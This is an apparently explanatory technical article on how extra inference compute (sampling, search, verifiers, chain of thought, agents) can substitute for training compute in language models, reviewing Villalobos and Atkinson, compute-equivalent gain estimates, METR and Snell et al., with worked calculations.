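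Villalobos and Atkinson also found that coverage in Minerva's mathematics results levelled off after a certain number of samples, much as the score under voting did. If AlphaCode's coverage would level off too with more samples, they write, their formula for unlimited submissions is invalid and the one for limited submissions should replace it. They therefore had low confidence that unlimited sampling is as promising as the 6 OOM figure suggests.

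Even when checking answers takes little compute, its benefit is limited by how accurate the checks are. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that if tests sometimes accept wrong programs, accuracy has an upper limit that more sampling cannot raise.

### What the rule predicts for different tasks

Villalobos and Atkinson used these fits to work out what to expect on three kinds of task, starting from a typical model of the time, such as GPT-4.

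| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 1–2 OOM | about 1 OOM |
| Tasks that involve reasoning in sequence or divide into easier parts | 2–3 OOM | about 2 OOM |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts | 5–6 OOM | 3–4 OOM |

The first row excludes tasks that need specific factual knowledge or very concrete skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. A model can multiply two numbers by taking more steps, but extra steps won't give it a fact it never learned, such as the date of a minor treaty.

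Villalobos and Atkinson inferred the second row, without a fit to a language model, from how they expected combined techniques to perform and from the observation that tree search and chain of thought seem to help most on tasks with successive steps. The closest data they found were for Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method in which a language model searches over alternative lines of reasoning. Its accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of nodes, as in tree search and sampling, but they did not turn this into an exchange rate.

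A saving of 2 OOM would be about as large as the difference in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4, by Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate, which leaves aside improvements in algorithms. They concluded that, on some tasks, a developer could use GPT-4 to simulate a model larger than any that existed at the time.

The third row applies to few tasks. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen such an exchange only in programming problems with automatic tests and in formal mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. They expected solutions to be easy to check only where the goal is a concrete result in a formal system. They thought few economically important tasks would qualify, though hacking and chip design might.

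How much training compute a developer can save also depends on how much inference the model already uses. Adding inference saves less if the model already writes out long reasoning or samples many answers, and Villalobos and Atkinson note that it would save nothing if the model already used every technique to the full. They placed GPT-3, PaLM and Chinchilla near the middle of the whole range. These models were expensive to run because they used neither pruning nor overtraining, but they also didn't use search or chain of thought, which would have increased inference compute further. They guessed that GPT-4 and its successors would be nearer the low-inference end, since companies that serve many users want to keep each answer cheap.

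### Why savings from several techniques rarely add up

If sampling and search each save 1 OOM of training compute, Villalobos and Atkinson expect that using both will save less than 2 OOM in most cases, because techniques that work in the same way interfere with each other. Search and sampling both run the same model many times on one question. A large enough sample would already contain many of the solutions that a search would find, so the second technique mostly repeats the work of the first.

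Pruning and overtraining have the same problem, since both reduce the number of parameters. The four techniques with fitted curves therefore either make the model smaller or run it more often, and only the second saves training compute. Chain of thought differs from sampling because each new token builds on the ones before it, so the two might combine better. But chain of thought had no exchange rate, so nobody could calculate the joint saving. The Minerva experiments do not separate the two effects either, because they used written reasoning throughout.

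Villalobos and Atkinson measured only one combination of techniques, in Hex, and the savings did add up. That combination paired search with a change in the balance between network size and amount of training. If a network is already compute-optimal, only search can reduce its training compute. Changing the balance helps a developer who has overtrained a model and could switch to a larger one with less training. The Hex result therefore does not show that two ways of adding inference compute can each save a full order of magnitude of training compute.

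They estimate that combining techniques can save at most around 2 to 3 OOM, because a third technique will usually add little. They do not expect new techniques to allow exchanges over more than 3 to 4 OOM, provided these behave like the known ones. Tasks whose answers take little compute to check are again the exception, and exchanges there could span 6 OOM or more.

### Which model the extra compute refers to

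Villalobos and Atkinson's caption for their chart of the sampling exchange contains two figures that are hard to reconcile. They write that the small model saves 1 OOM of training compute by spending an additional 1.5 OOM of inference compute "relative to a non-augmented model", and then that a small model can simulate one that is 1 OOM larger after 3 OOM of additional inference compute. Both sentences are about the same small model, but a 3 OOM increase in compute is about 30 times as large as a 1.5 OOM increase.

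The first figure must be relative to the larger model, because the small model saves training compute only in comparison with that one. The second could be relative to the small model's own compute for a single answer. In that case, the increase should exceed 1.5 OOM by however many OOM more compute the larger model uses per answer.

Estimates of this difference range from about 0.5 to 1 OOM. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that one inference takes about the square root of the training compute, so a model with ten times the training compute needs about 0.5 OOM more compute per answer. AlphaCode's models differ more than that. The largest has 145 times the parameters of the smallest and took about 400 times the training compute, or about 0.8 OOM of parameters for each OOM of training compute. If "1 OOM larger" means ten times the parameters, the difference is 1 OOM.

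| Assumption about the larger model | Calculation | Increase over one answer from the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal, ten times the training | 1.5 + 0.5 | 2 OOM (100×) |
| AlphaCode's ratio of size to training | 1.5 + 0.8 | 2.3 OOM (200×) |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.5 + 1 | 2.5 OOM (about 320×) |
| Compute-optimal, generates ten programs | 1.5 + 0.5 + 1 | 3 OOM (1,000×) |

Only the last assumption, that the larger model generates ten programs (the number it may submit) while the small model's count starts from one, gives 3 OOM. Villalobos and Atkinson do not mention it, and neither the caption nor the rest of their text makes clear which baseline they meant.

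The owner of the small model should therefore expect to need at least 2 OOM more inference compute than a single answer takes (enough to generate 100 answers), and possibly 3 OOM more (enough for 1,000).

### How later work uses the rule

Later publications reduce the rule to a single number, though not always the same one. Epoch AI built it into an economic model of automation, *GATE* (2025), with the formula

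effective training compute = C × ι^(1/m)

where C is the compute of the largest training run, ι (iota) is the factor by which inference compute increases, and m is the exchange rate, which *GATE* puts between 1 and 2. If C is 10³⁰ FLOP and the model uses a hundred times as much inference, then m = 2 gives the equivalent of 10³¹ FLOP of training. With m = 1, the result is 10³², and with the 1.45 from AlphaCode it is about 2.4 × 10³¹. The choice of m thus changes the estimated benefit by up to a factor of ten.

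*GATE* keeps m constant even though the exchange rate worsens towards the end of a span, but it does set a maximum for ι. Beyond that maximum, a task too complex for the trained model requires a larger model, however much inference compute is available. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* also limits the exchange to a span, often a few orders of magnitude wide, with diminishing returns outside it.

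Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives the same range in reverse, with 1 order of magnitude (OOM) more inference compute often improving performance as much as 0.5 to 1 OOM more pre-training compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the most favourable end of the range, a one-to-one trade, and cites Villalobos and Atkinson for the view that performance stays the same if training compute doubles and inference compute halves. If it took 1.45 OOM of inference compute to replace 1 OOM of training compute, a model with half the training compute would need about 2.7 times the inference compute instead of twice as much.

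Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* also uses the one-for-one version, as a deliberate simplification. In its example, a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 to answer all its users. If the company trains with 10 units instead, it can serve the same users equally well with 10 units of inference compute, and its total falls from 101 to 20.

The same reasoning works for other rates. Suppose 1 OOM of training replaces α OOM of inference. Increasing training compute T by 1% then reduces total inference compute I by about α%. This lowers the total as long as α × I is larger than T, so the total is smallest when T = α × I. At a rate of 1.45, training should take about 59% of the total. Epoch AI points out that this result depends only on the rate near the company's present position, so the exchange need not hold over many orders of magnitude.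 The result fails if the company has already used the full span of the tradeoff, because no further exchange is available at a reasonable rate.

All these figures are based on experiments with models that had no special training to reason at length. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) compares the rule with newer results that include models with this training.

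## Measuring a gain as extra training compute

In December 2023, Villalobos published a wider survey with Davidson, Denain and Bas. Besides sampling and search, it covers techniques that hardly change inference, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. The published results were hard to compare because some papers report accuracy and others report how well a model predicts text, and a gain of five points on one test may mean more than a gain of ten on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into the increase in training compute that would have the same effect, which they call the compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

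### How to calculate the gain

The definition has four steps:

1. Take a model with training compute C and no added technique, and measure its performance p. The training should be compute-optimal, so that C is the least compute that gives p.
2. Add the technique to a model with the same training compute, and measure the new performance p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
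4. Divide the two: CEG = C′ / C.

If a model using a technique does as well as a model without it that was trained with five times the compute, the technique's gain is 5. This figure applies only to that technique, test, and family of models.

Step 3 is the difficult one, because few people can afford to train a series of large models just to find C′. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and used published scores instead. Where possible, they looked for a small model with the technique that beat a larger one without it. The larger model's training compute was then not enough to match the technique, so C′ must be higher, and the ratio between the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain. For example, the 6B GPT-3 model with a verifier beat the fine-tuned 175B model. Both had read 300 billion tokens in training, so their training compute differs by the same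 factor as their size, and the gain is more than 26. (The smaller model has about 6.7 billion parameters, which is why the figure is 26 and not 29.)

Where no such pair existed, they assumed that performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. They used this log-linear method for an experiment by Lightman and colleagues (2023), *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which compared two ways of training a verifier for mathematics. With outcome supervision, the verifier learns only from whether the final answer is right, so it also learns to approve solutions that reach the right number through bad reasoning. With process supervision, people mark every step of each solution. Process supervision raised the score by about 8 percentage points. In the same experiments, about 200 times as much training compute raised the score under outcome supervision from 52% to 72%, or by 20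 points. If each unit of log C adds b points, then

20 = b × log 200

8 = b × log CEG

Dividing one equation by the other removes b:

CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The baseline here already had a verifier, so this gain comes from training the verifier better. Better training doesn't add to the compute per answer, but it takes a lot of human labour, which the CEG doesn't include. At five seconds each, the experiment's 800,000 step labels would take over 1,100 hours.

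### What the gains cost at inference

The table lists some of the gains alongside the inference compute they require. The last column is the logarithm of the extra inference compute divided by the logarithm of the gain, which gives an exchange rate like those of Villalobos and Atkinson. Most of these rates are upper limits, because the gains are lower bounds.

| Technique | Test | CEG | Inference compute per answer | OOM of inference per OOM of training |
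|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, 100 solutions | school mathematics | over 26 | 200× | at most 1.6 |
| Chain of thought | several reasoning tests | over 9 | up to 10× | at most about 1 |
| LATS agent | short programs | over 10 | about 80× | at most 1.9 |
| A million samples instead of a thousand (AlphaCode) | programming contests | over 100 | 1,000× | at most 1.5 |
| Toolformer | facts, arithmetic and dates | over 20 | 1× | none |
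| Text retrieval | predicting Wikipedia text | about 43 | under 1.1× | almost none |

The first four rates lie between about 1 and 2, close to the rule of thumb. They don't confirm it independently, because the earlier estimate for sampling was also based on the AlphaCode data. They also measure the extra inference relative to what the small model used before. The rates would be lower if measured relative to the compute the larger model uses to produce an answer.

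Toolformer is a 6.7B model that learned to call a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. The extra training took about 0.1% of the original compute. It then scored higher than GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. A calculator multiplies two numbers with almost no compute, and a search engine can supply facts that the model never learned.

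Text retrieval, which lets a model consult similar passages in a database as it writes, increases inference compute by less than 10%. These gains are limited to particular tasks. Toolformer did not get noticeably better at translation even though it could use a translation system, and retrieval gave almost no improvement on two of four text-prediction tests. The inference figures appear to count only the language model's own compute, not the compute used by the search engine or other tools.

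### An agent against a bare model

An agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the actions it proposes, such as running code, and returns the results to the model. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) adapted Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, to language-model agents. A search must be able to return to an earlier position, which is easy with text because the program can copy the earlier text back into the model's input.

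They tested their agent, LATS, on HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues had written for Codex. For each problem, the search proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes four tests of its own for the program it has to produce.
2. The search chooses which earlier attempt to continue from, by a rule like AlphaZero's but without the network's move probabilities.
3. The model writes five new programs from that point, and the computer runs them on the tests.
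4. The share of tests that a program passes becomes its value, and the search updates the averages along the path, as AlphaZero does.
5. If a program fails, the model writes a comment on what went wrong, and the search adds this comment to the input for later attempts.

LATS runs for at most eight rounds, then submits the program with the highest value. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this takes 80 calls to the model, because each of the eight rounds produces five programs, and each program takes one call to write and another to comment on. The search uses fewer calls when it succeeds early.

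With LATS, GPT-3.5 solved 83.8% of the problems, while GPT-4 alone solved 80.1%. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Using common estimates of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, Davidson and colleagues estimated that the gain from LATS was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 10-fold.

This comparison was uneven because GPT-3.5 could run its programs, read the error messages and try up to 40 times, while GPT-4 had to write a program without running it. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same search, it solved 92.7% of the problems. It also reached 91.0% with Reflexion, a simpler agent that revises one attempt after another. Davidson and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be unfair and that the CEG is meaningless for tasks a bare model cannot do. They recommend comparing one agent with another.

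On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with Reflexion solved 68.1% of the problems and GPT-4 with Reflexion solved 91.0%, a difference of 22.9 points for an estimated tenfold increase in training compute. Replacing Reflexion with LATS raised GPT-3.5's score by 15.7 points. By the log-linear method, that gain is roughly equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(15.7/22.9), or about 5, which is half the lower bound from the comparison with GPT-4 on its own.

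HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. LATS scored 39 points more on it than ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. Davidson and colleagues assumed that ten times the training compute adds 15 points, so they estimated the gain as equivalent to 10^(39/15), or about 400, times the training compute. They consider this very uncertain because the 15-point figure is based on only two models. The agents also learned whether each answer was right, so LATS could keep searching until it found a correct one. Its score is therefore closer to coverage than to the accuracy of a single submitted answer.

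### When more training barely raises the score

In the log-linear formula, the effect of extra training is in the denominator of the exponent, so the computed gain rises when extra training helps less. Suppose that 200 times the training compute had added only 10 points in the verifier experiment, instead of 20. The same 8-point improvement from process supervision would then count as a gain of 200^(8/10), or about 69. If the extra training had added only 4 points, the gain would be 40,000.

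Davidson and colleagues calculated that mathematical training combined with majority voting improved Minerva's performance as much as multiplying its training compute by 6 on GSM8K, 12 on the MMLU questions, 2,400 on the MIT problems and 1,200,000 on MATH.

The last figure can be reconstructed from PaLM's scores on MATH without the mathematical training, which Lewkowycz and colleagues give as 1.5% for the 8B model and 8.8% for the 540B model. A straight line through these two points rises by 4 percentage points per order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute. Minerva 8B with voting scored 25.4%, about 24 points above PaLM 8B, so reaching that score along the line would take about 6 OOM more training compute than PaLM 8B used. A gain of 1,200,000 times implies a training run of about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 18,000 times what PaLM 540B used.

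The data don't support extending a straight line that far beyond the largest model. Accuracy often follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then rising steeply, so a line fitted to the flat part makes further training look almost useless. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and conclude that the log-linear model does not describe how performance scales. In a later calculation for models trained to reason, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* used an S-shaped curve instead.

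A direct comparison is more reliable here. Minerva 8B without voting beat PaLM 540B on MATH, so the gain from the mathematical training was equivalent to more than 67 times the training compute. But that figure also depends on PaLM 540B being weak at math for its size.

### When the large model has too little training

Google trained every PaLM model on 780 billion tokens. That is about 1.4 tokens per parameter for the 540B model and 12.6 for the 62B model, compared with the Chinchilla ratio of about 20. The compute that went into PaLM 540B would have produced a stronger model if it had been split better between model size and training text, and a small model would have had more trouble beating it. Comparing PaLM models therefore overstates the gain from chain of thought.

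To check this, Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with results from Lanham and colleagues (2023), *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, because they expected its models to be less undertrained than PaLM. At 52 billion parameters, chain of thought gave a gain of 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests, far below the 9 they had found with PaLM. If chain of thought again took ten times as much inference compute, a gain of 1.5 would mean an exchange rate of almost 6 to 1, about the worst that Villalobos and Atkinson counted as efficient.

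Training is only part of the explanation. Most of these tests also involve less mathematics and symbolic reasoning than the earlier ones. The method failed on AQuA, the one mathematical test. The 175B model did worse than the 52B model when both answered directly, so the fitted line sloped downwards and gave a meaningless gain of 0.05. Chain of thought still raised the 175B model's score on this test by more than 10 points.

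### One technique can have several gains

If a technique helps large models more than small ones, its gain also depends on the score at which it is measured. Suppose that plain models and models with the technique both score 0 at 10²² FLOP, and that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points for plain models and 15 for models with the technique. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the plain model scores 20 and the improved one 30. The plain model would need 10²⁵ FLOP to reach 30, so by the four-step definition the gain is 10. At a score of 20, however, the technique reduces the training compute needed by a factor of only 4.6, from 10²⁴ to about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

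Davidson and colleagues consider the two definitions equally valid. A developer who wants a small model to replace a particular large one needs the figure for savings, which is the smaller of the two in this example.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) compares 47 models on GSM8K when they answer directly, write out their reasoning first (chain of thought), or vote among five written solutions. The advantage of chain of thought over direct answers grows strongly as models become more capable, while the further advantage of voting grows much less. Microsoft's small Phi models and models trained mainly on code begin to benefit from chain of thought earlier than others, but their advantage then grows more slowly. A gain measured on one model family may therefore not hold for another of the same size.

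The clearest measurements of how a CEG varies with scale concern changes to pre-training. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of up to 29 million parameters under controlled conditions to compare the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. They therefore treat the CEG as a function of compute rather than a single number.

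They also tested whether gains multiply. The gains from a set of improvements, measured one at a time, multiplied to 21.7, but the improvements together gave a gain of only 7.9. Davidson and colleagues had suspected the same of techniques added after training. The largest gains in their survey came from combinations such as Minerva's, but few of the papers they used reported results for both the separate techniques and the combination.

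### Controlled measurements after 2023

In their summary for Epoch AI, Davidson and colleagues put the typical gain on relevant tests at 5 to 30 times the training compute. This range comes from papers that introduced the techniques, whose authors had reason to choose tests that favored them. Authors are also more likely to include a comparison with a larger model when their technique does better. Davidson and colleagues considered individual estimates noisy and asked for controlled experiments with one family of models and tests chosen in advance.

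METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do, came closer to this. It assembled 195 tasks that it had not used to develop its agents. They included programming, repairing servers, answering science questions and making rough numerical estimates. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point performance had levelled off. METR then measured the effects of its own improvements and OpenAI's post-training separately.

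OpenAI's post-training (all the training after the initial stage) raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to 30% with the same simple agent program. METR gives the difference as 26 points and describes it as comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better prompts and tools, and had the model propose eight actions at every step, from which a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose one. Together, these additions raised the success rate by another 8 points, to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant. The agent with the reward model used about twice as many tokens per step, because the reward model also had to process everything.

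METR did not calculate a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), but its results allow a rough estimate. If GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's post-training was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, within the range of 5 to 30. On the same scale, METR's additions were worth a factor of 10^(8/26), or about 2, which is below the range. The tenfold ratio between the two models is a guess. Each success rate also has a margin of error of about 6 points, so METR's additions might have had no effect or a considerably larger one.

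The different starting points probably explain much of the difference. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for GPT-4 as it was before post-training, so a better prompt might have reduced the measured gain from OpenAI's post-training. When METR added its own techniques, the model could already follow instructions and use tools, so there was less left to improve. METR also had limited access to the model and left out some obvious methods, such as training it on human demonstrations of the tasks. METR expected that considerable room for improvement remained.

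Some additions made performance worse. Two publicly available agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple agent with the same model, even after METR had adapted them to its tests. Compared with the simple agent, these more elaborate programs had a gain below 1.

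## Comparisons at equal compute since 2024

Early experiments tested whether a small model can match a larger one. In 2024, researchers began to test whether a fixed amount of compute is better used to train a larger model or to run a smaller one for longer on each question.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues made one of the first equal-compute comparisons of language models. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 test problems from MATH. Like Villalobos and Atkinson, they expected extra inference to help more with reasoning than with missing knowledge.

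### Checking a solution step by step

The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues built in 2021 scored finished solutions. A step-level verifier, or process reward model, scores a solution after every step, so a program can drop a bad attempt before the model finishes it. Snell and colleagues first tried to train one on the human step labels published by Lightman and colleagues. The resulting verifier was easy to exploit, probably because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4 and differed from PaLM 2's.

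They then made labels automatically. The model wrote several continuations from each step of a solution, and a program checked what share reached the correct answer. The verifier learned to predict this share, so its score for a step estimates the model's chance of getting the answer right from that point.

The simplest way to use the verifier is best-of-N. The model writes N complete solutions, the system adds up the scores of all solutions that have the same final answer, and it submits the answer with the highest total. Beam search uses the verifier during the writing:

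1. The model writes N different first steps.
2. The verifier scores them.
3. The program keeps the best N/M and discards the rest.
4. The model continues each remaining solution in M different ways, which makes N candidates again.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the solutions are complete, for at most 40 rounds, and then chooses among the final N as in best-of-N.

With N = 16 and M = 4, the search keeps four partial solutions in each round and extends each in four ways. It generates about as much text as sixteen separate solutions.

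Snell and colleagues also tested lookahead search, which is closer to the tree search used in Hex. For each step to be scored, the model writes up to k further steps, and the verifier's score at the end of them is used as the score for the original step. This should make the scores more accurate, but it takes k + 1 times as much compute.

With small budgets, beam search was clearly better than best-of-N. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often did worse than best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worse than both for the same compute. Like Cobbe and colleagues before them, Snell and colleagues blame wrong solutions that score highly. Some of these ended in repetitive steps with no content, and others were only one or two steps long.

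### Revising an answer, and choosing a method by difficulty

A model can also use extra compute to improve on its own earlier attempts. Asking a model to correct itself had not worked well in mathematics, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 to do it. They sampled 64 answers to each problem and built training examples in which up to four wrong answers came before a right one. They preferred wrong answers whose text was similar to the right one, so that the model would learn to fix mistakes rather than start again.

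The fine-tuned model became more accurate with each revision, even beyond the four it had seen in training. But it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the system chose its final answer from the whole chain of revisions, by a vote or with a verifier. With this method, a chain of N revisions did slightly better than N independent answers.

Which method worked best depended on how hard the question was for the model. Snell and colleagues measured difficulty by sampling 2,048 answers to each question and sorting the questions into five equal groups by the share of correct answers. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget increased, while best-of-N did not. On the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest group, no method made much progress. When the model revised its answers, a single long chain of revisions worked best on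 easy questions, while harder ones needed several chains in parallel, perhaps because the model first had to find the right approach.

They then chose the best method for each group, using half of the questions to make the choice and the other half to test it. This reached about the same accuracy as best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute. With search, for example, 16 solutions did nearly as well as 64 with best-of-N.

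Outside a test, nobody knows the right answers, so a question's difficulty can't be estimated from the share of the model's answers that are correct. Snell and colleagues showed that the verifier's average score can be used instead with little loss, except at larger search budgets. But they needed 2,048 answers per question to calculate that average, eight times their largest budget for solving the question. They did not count this compute, and they left quicker estimates of difficulty to future work.

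### The budget that makes the comparison equal

Suppose a larger model has M times the parameters of a smaller one, and both train on the same D tokens. Let I be the number of tokens that either model would generate over its lifetime if it answered every question once. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds training and inference together as 6ND + 2NI. If the smaller model uses k times as much inference per question, the totals are

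larger model: 6MND + 2MNI

smaller model: 6ND + 2NkI

Setting them equal and dividing by 2N gives 3MD + MI = 3D + kI. With R = I/D, the ratio of lifetime inference tokens to training tokens, this becomes

k = M + 3(M − 1)/R

The first term, M, is there because each token from the larger model takes M times as much compute. The second is the compute saved on training, divided among all the answers. For a model ten times larger, the budgets are:

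| Lifetime inference tokens per training token (R) | Inference allowed per question, relative to one answer from the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 280× |
| 1 | 37× |
| 10 | 12.7× |
| very large | close to 10× |

A small model that is rarely used can therefore generate hundreds of answers per question before it loses its advantage. A heavily used one can generate little more than ten, because the compute saved in training is small compared with all the compute it will use to generate answers. It has to do better with those ten answers than the larger model does with one.

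Popular services reach this point quickly. Villalobos and Atkinson imagined a service that answers 300 million questions a day. At 1,000 tokens per answer, it would generate 0.3 trillion tokens a day. A model trained on two trillion tokens, like Llama 2, would reach R = 1 in a week and R = 10 in a little over two months. Snell and colleagues expect R to be far above 1 in many large-scale products and far below 1 when a developer uses a model's answers only to train the model further.

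The formula can also be used to test the 2023 rule of thumb. In the AlphaCode fit, making up for a tenfold difference in training compute took 28 times the larger model's inference compute. If the larger model has ten times the parameters, that is 280 times what the small model uses for one answer, which equals the formula's budget at R = 0.1. If the small model needs that much compute, the imagined service would do better with the larger model before the end of its first day.

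Snell and colleagues held the training text constant, as Meta did for its Llama models. A compute-optimal model with M times the parameters would also be trained on M times as much text, so the second term would become 3(M² − 1)/R, with R still measured against the small model's training tokens. For M = 10 and R = 1, the small model could then use 307 times its usual inference compute instead of 37 times, but it would be compared with a stronger model.

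### A model fourteen times larger

Snell and colleagues compared their small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters. They set R at 0.16, 0.79 and 22. By the formula, the small model may then use 258, 63 or 16 times its usual inference compute, which corresponds almost exactly to budgets of 256, 64 and 16 answers.

Extra inference was generally the better use of compute on easier questions, and on some harder ones when R was low. The larger model was often better on the two hardest groups. At R = 22, the small model kept its advantage mainly on easy questions. Snell and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of compute cannot be exchanged one for one, although some later work assumes they can.

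Several choices in the experiment favour the small model. The larger one gave only a single answer, always taking the most probable next token, and had no verifier or revisions. Snell and colleagues chose the small model's methods according to question difficulty, and they used the correct answers to group the questions by difficulty. They measured its budget in generated answers and left out the verifier's compute. Because they had fine-tuned the verifier from the same base model, reading an answer takes about as much compute as writing it, so a budget of 16 answers would cover only about eight if the verifier were counted. The larger model might also have done better if some of its training compute had been used to train on more text. The small model's losses on hard questions and under heavy use are therefore more convincing than its wins.

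Snell's later doctoral thesis, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (2026), describes two further drawbacks of extra inference. Users wait longer, and the system handles each question separately, so it repeats much of the same work for related questions. Snell proposes having the model study a document or other context before anyone asks about it. This preparation also takes compute, but total compute can fall if people ask enough questions about the same context.

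### Small models with large verifiers

*Inference Scaling Laws*, also from August 2024, gave both sides the same methods. It compared Llemma 7B and Llemma 34B, two models specialised in mathematics, and introduced a search called REBASE. Beam search discards all but the best steps, while REBASE gives each step a share of the budget that depends on its score. If step j has score R_j and there are B solutions left to complete, the model writes

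W_j = B × e^(R_j/T) / Σ e^(R_i/T)

continuations of it, rounded to a whole number. The constant T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. With T = 0.2 and a budget of 16, three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 get nine, six and one continuations. A promising step thus gets more attention, but the search does not depend entirely on the verifier's first choice.

The paper reports that the 7B model needed about half as much inference compute as the 34B model for similar accuracy. However, every system used the same 34B verifier, and the compute figures appear to leave it out. The figure per answer is 4.8 times as high for the 34B system as for the 7B system, almost exactly the ratio of the two generators' sizes. If both totals included a 34B verifier, the ratio would be less than 2. The fourth column below adds the verifier, assuming it reads each generated token once.

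| Generator and method | Solutions | Reported compute (10¹⁴ FLOP) | With verifier (10¹⁴ FLOP) | MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, independent samples | 256 | 10.0 | 59 | 45.5% |
| 7B, REBASE | 32 | 1.5 | 8.7 | 46.8% |
| 34B, independent samples | 64 | 12.1 | 24 | 46.7% |
| 34B, REBASE | 32 | 7.1 | 14 | 49.2% |

When the verifier's compute is included, the 7B model with REBASE still matches the 34B model with independent samples, using about a third of the compute. But if the 7B model also uses independent samples, it needs more than twice as much compute as the 34B model and scores slightly lower. Instead of the reported twofold saving, the smaller system would use about 1.5 times the larger system's compute, because the small model writes more text for the verifier to read. Most of the benefit in the table therefore comes from the better search, which also helps the 34B model.

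The same paper fitted the best model size for a given inference budget, using Pythia models on GSM8K. The fit is log C = 1.19 × log N + 2.03, where C is the inference compute per question and N is the best model size. When the budget grows tenfold, the best model becomes about seven times larger and generates only 1.4 times as many tokens. Small models score best on small budgets, but their scores level off early, and after that a larger model scores higher for the same compute.

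*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported a match across a much wider gap in model size. Llama 3.2 1B, with a budget of 512 solutions per problem, scored 72.2% on the same 500 MATH problems, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 71.4% with a single chain of thought. On the 30 harder problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the 1B model solved three and the 405B model solved seven. A 3B model beat the 405B model on both tests, scoring 75.6% on MATH and solving nine AIME problems.

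Liu and colleagues calculate that the 3B model also needed less inference compute, 3.07 × 10¹⁷ FLOP against 4.25 × 10¹⁷ for the 405B model. Under the 2N formula, the 3B figure corresponds to 256 solutions to each of 500 problems, at about 400 tokens per solution. That length is plausible for the solutions alone, so the figure probably excludes the verifier's compute. Liu and colleagues tested verifiers from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. If the smallest verifier read every token, the total would be 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, slightly more than the 405B model used. With a 7B verifier it would be about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and with a 72B verifier 25 times the reported figure. The 3B model still took far less compute to train than the 405B model.

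Their comparison with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, has a similar problem. A 7B model with extra inference beat R1 on AIME and reportedly used a fifth of its inference compute. The figures seem to count all of R1's 671 billion parameters, although it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion per token. Counting only those 37 billion, R1 needed about a quarter of the 7B model's inference compute. The 7B model had also learned from 800,000 solutions derived from R1, and its training compute figure does not include the training of R1.

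A verifier also has to suit the model whose solutions it scores. With some of the verifiers that Liu and colleagues tried, search did worse than a simple majority vote, probably because those verifiers were trained on a different model's solutions. The choice of verifier also affects compute, even when the nominal number of solutions is the same. The same model wrote nearly twice as many tokens with one verifier as with another.

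### Giving the larger model the same help

A larger model can usually use the same search or voting method as a smaller one, as GPT-4 did with LATS. Comparing the smaller model's result with a single answer from the larger model is useful to someone who already uses the larger model that way and wants to replace it. For a developer who can choose both the model and the method, the comparison should be between the best results each model can reach with the same compute, with search or voting available to both.

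The matched budget changes accordingly. If the larger model generates j answers per question, the small model may use

k = jM + 3(M − 1)/R

With M = 10, R = 1 and ten answers from the larger model, the small model may generate 127 answers instead of 37. But its score may already have levelled off by then.

Liu and colleagues applied the same methods to Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. The improvement over a single chain of thought was 45 percentage points for the 0.5B model and 8 for the 72B model. With these methods, the 7B model scored 91.0% and the 72B model 91.8%, a difference of four problems out of 500. The 7B model needed a 72B verifier to reach that score. With a 7B verifier it scored 88.0%, still above the 83.8% that the 72B model scored with a single chain of thought.

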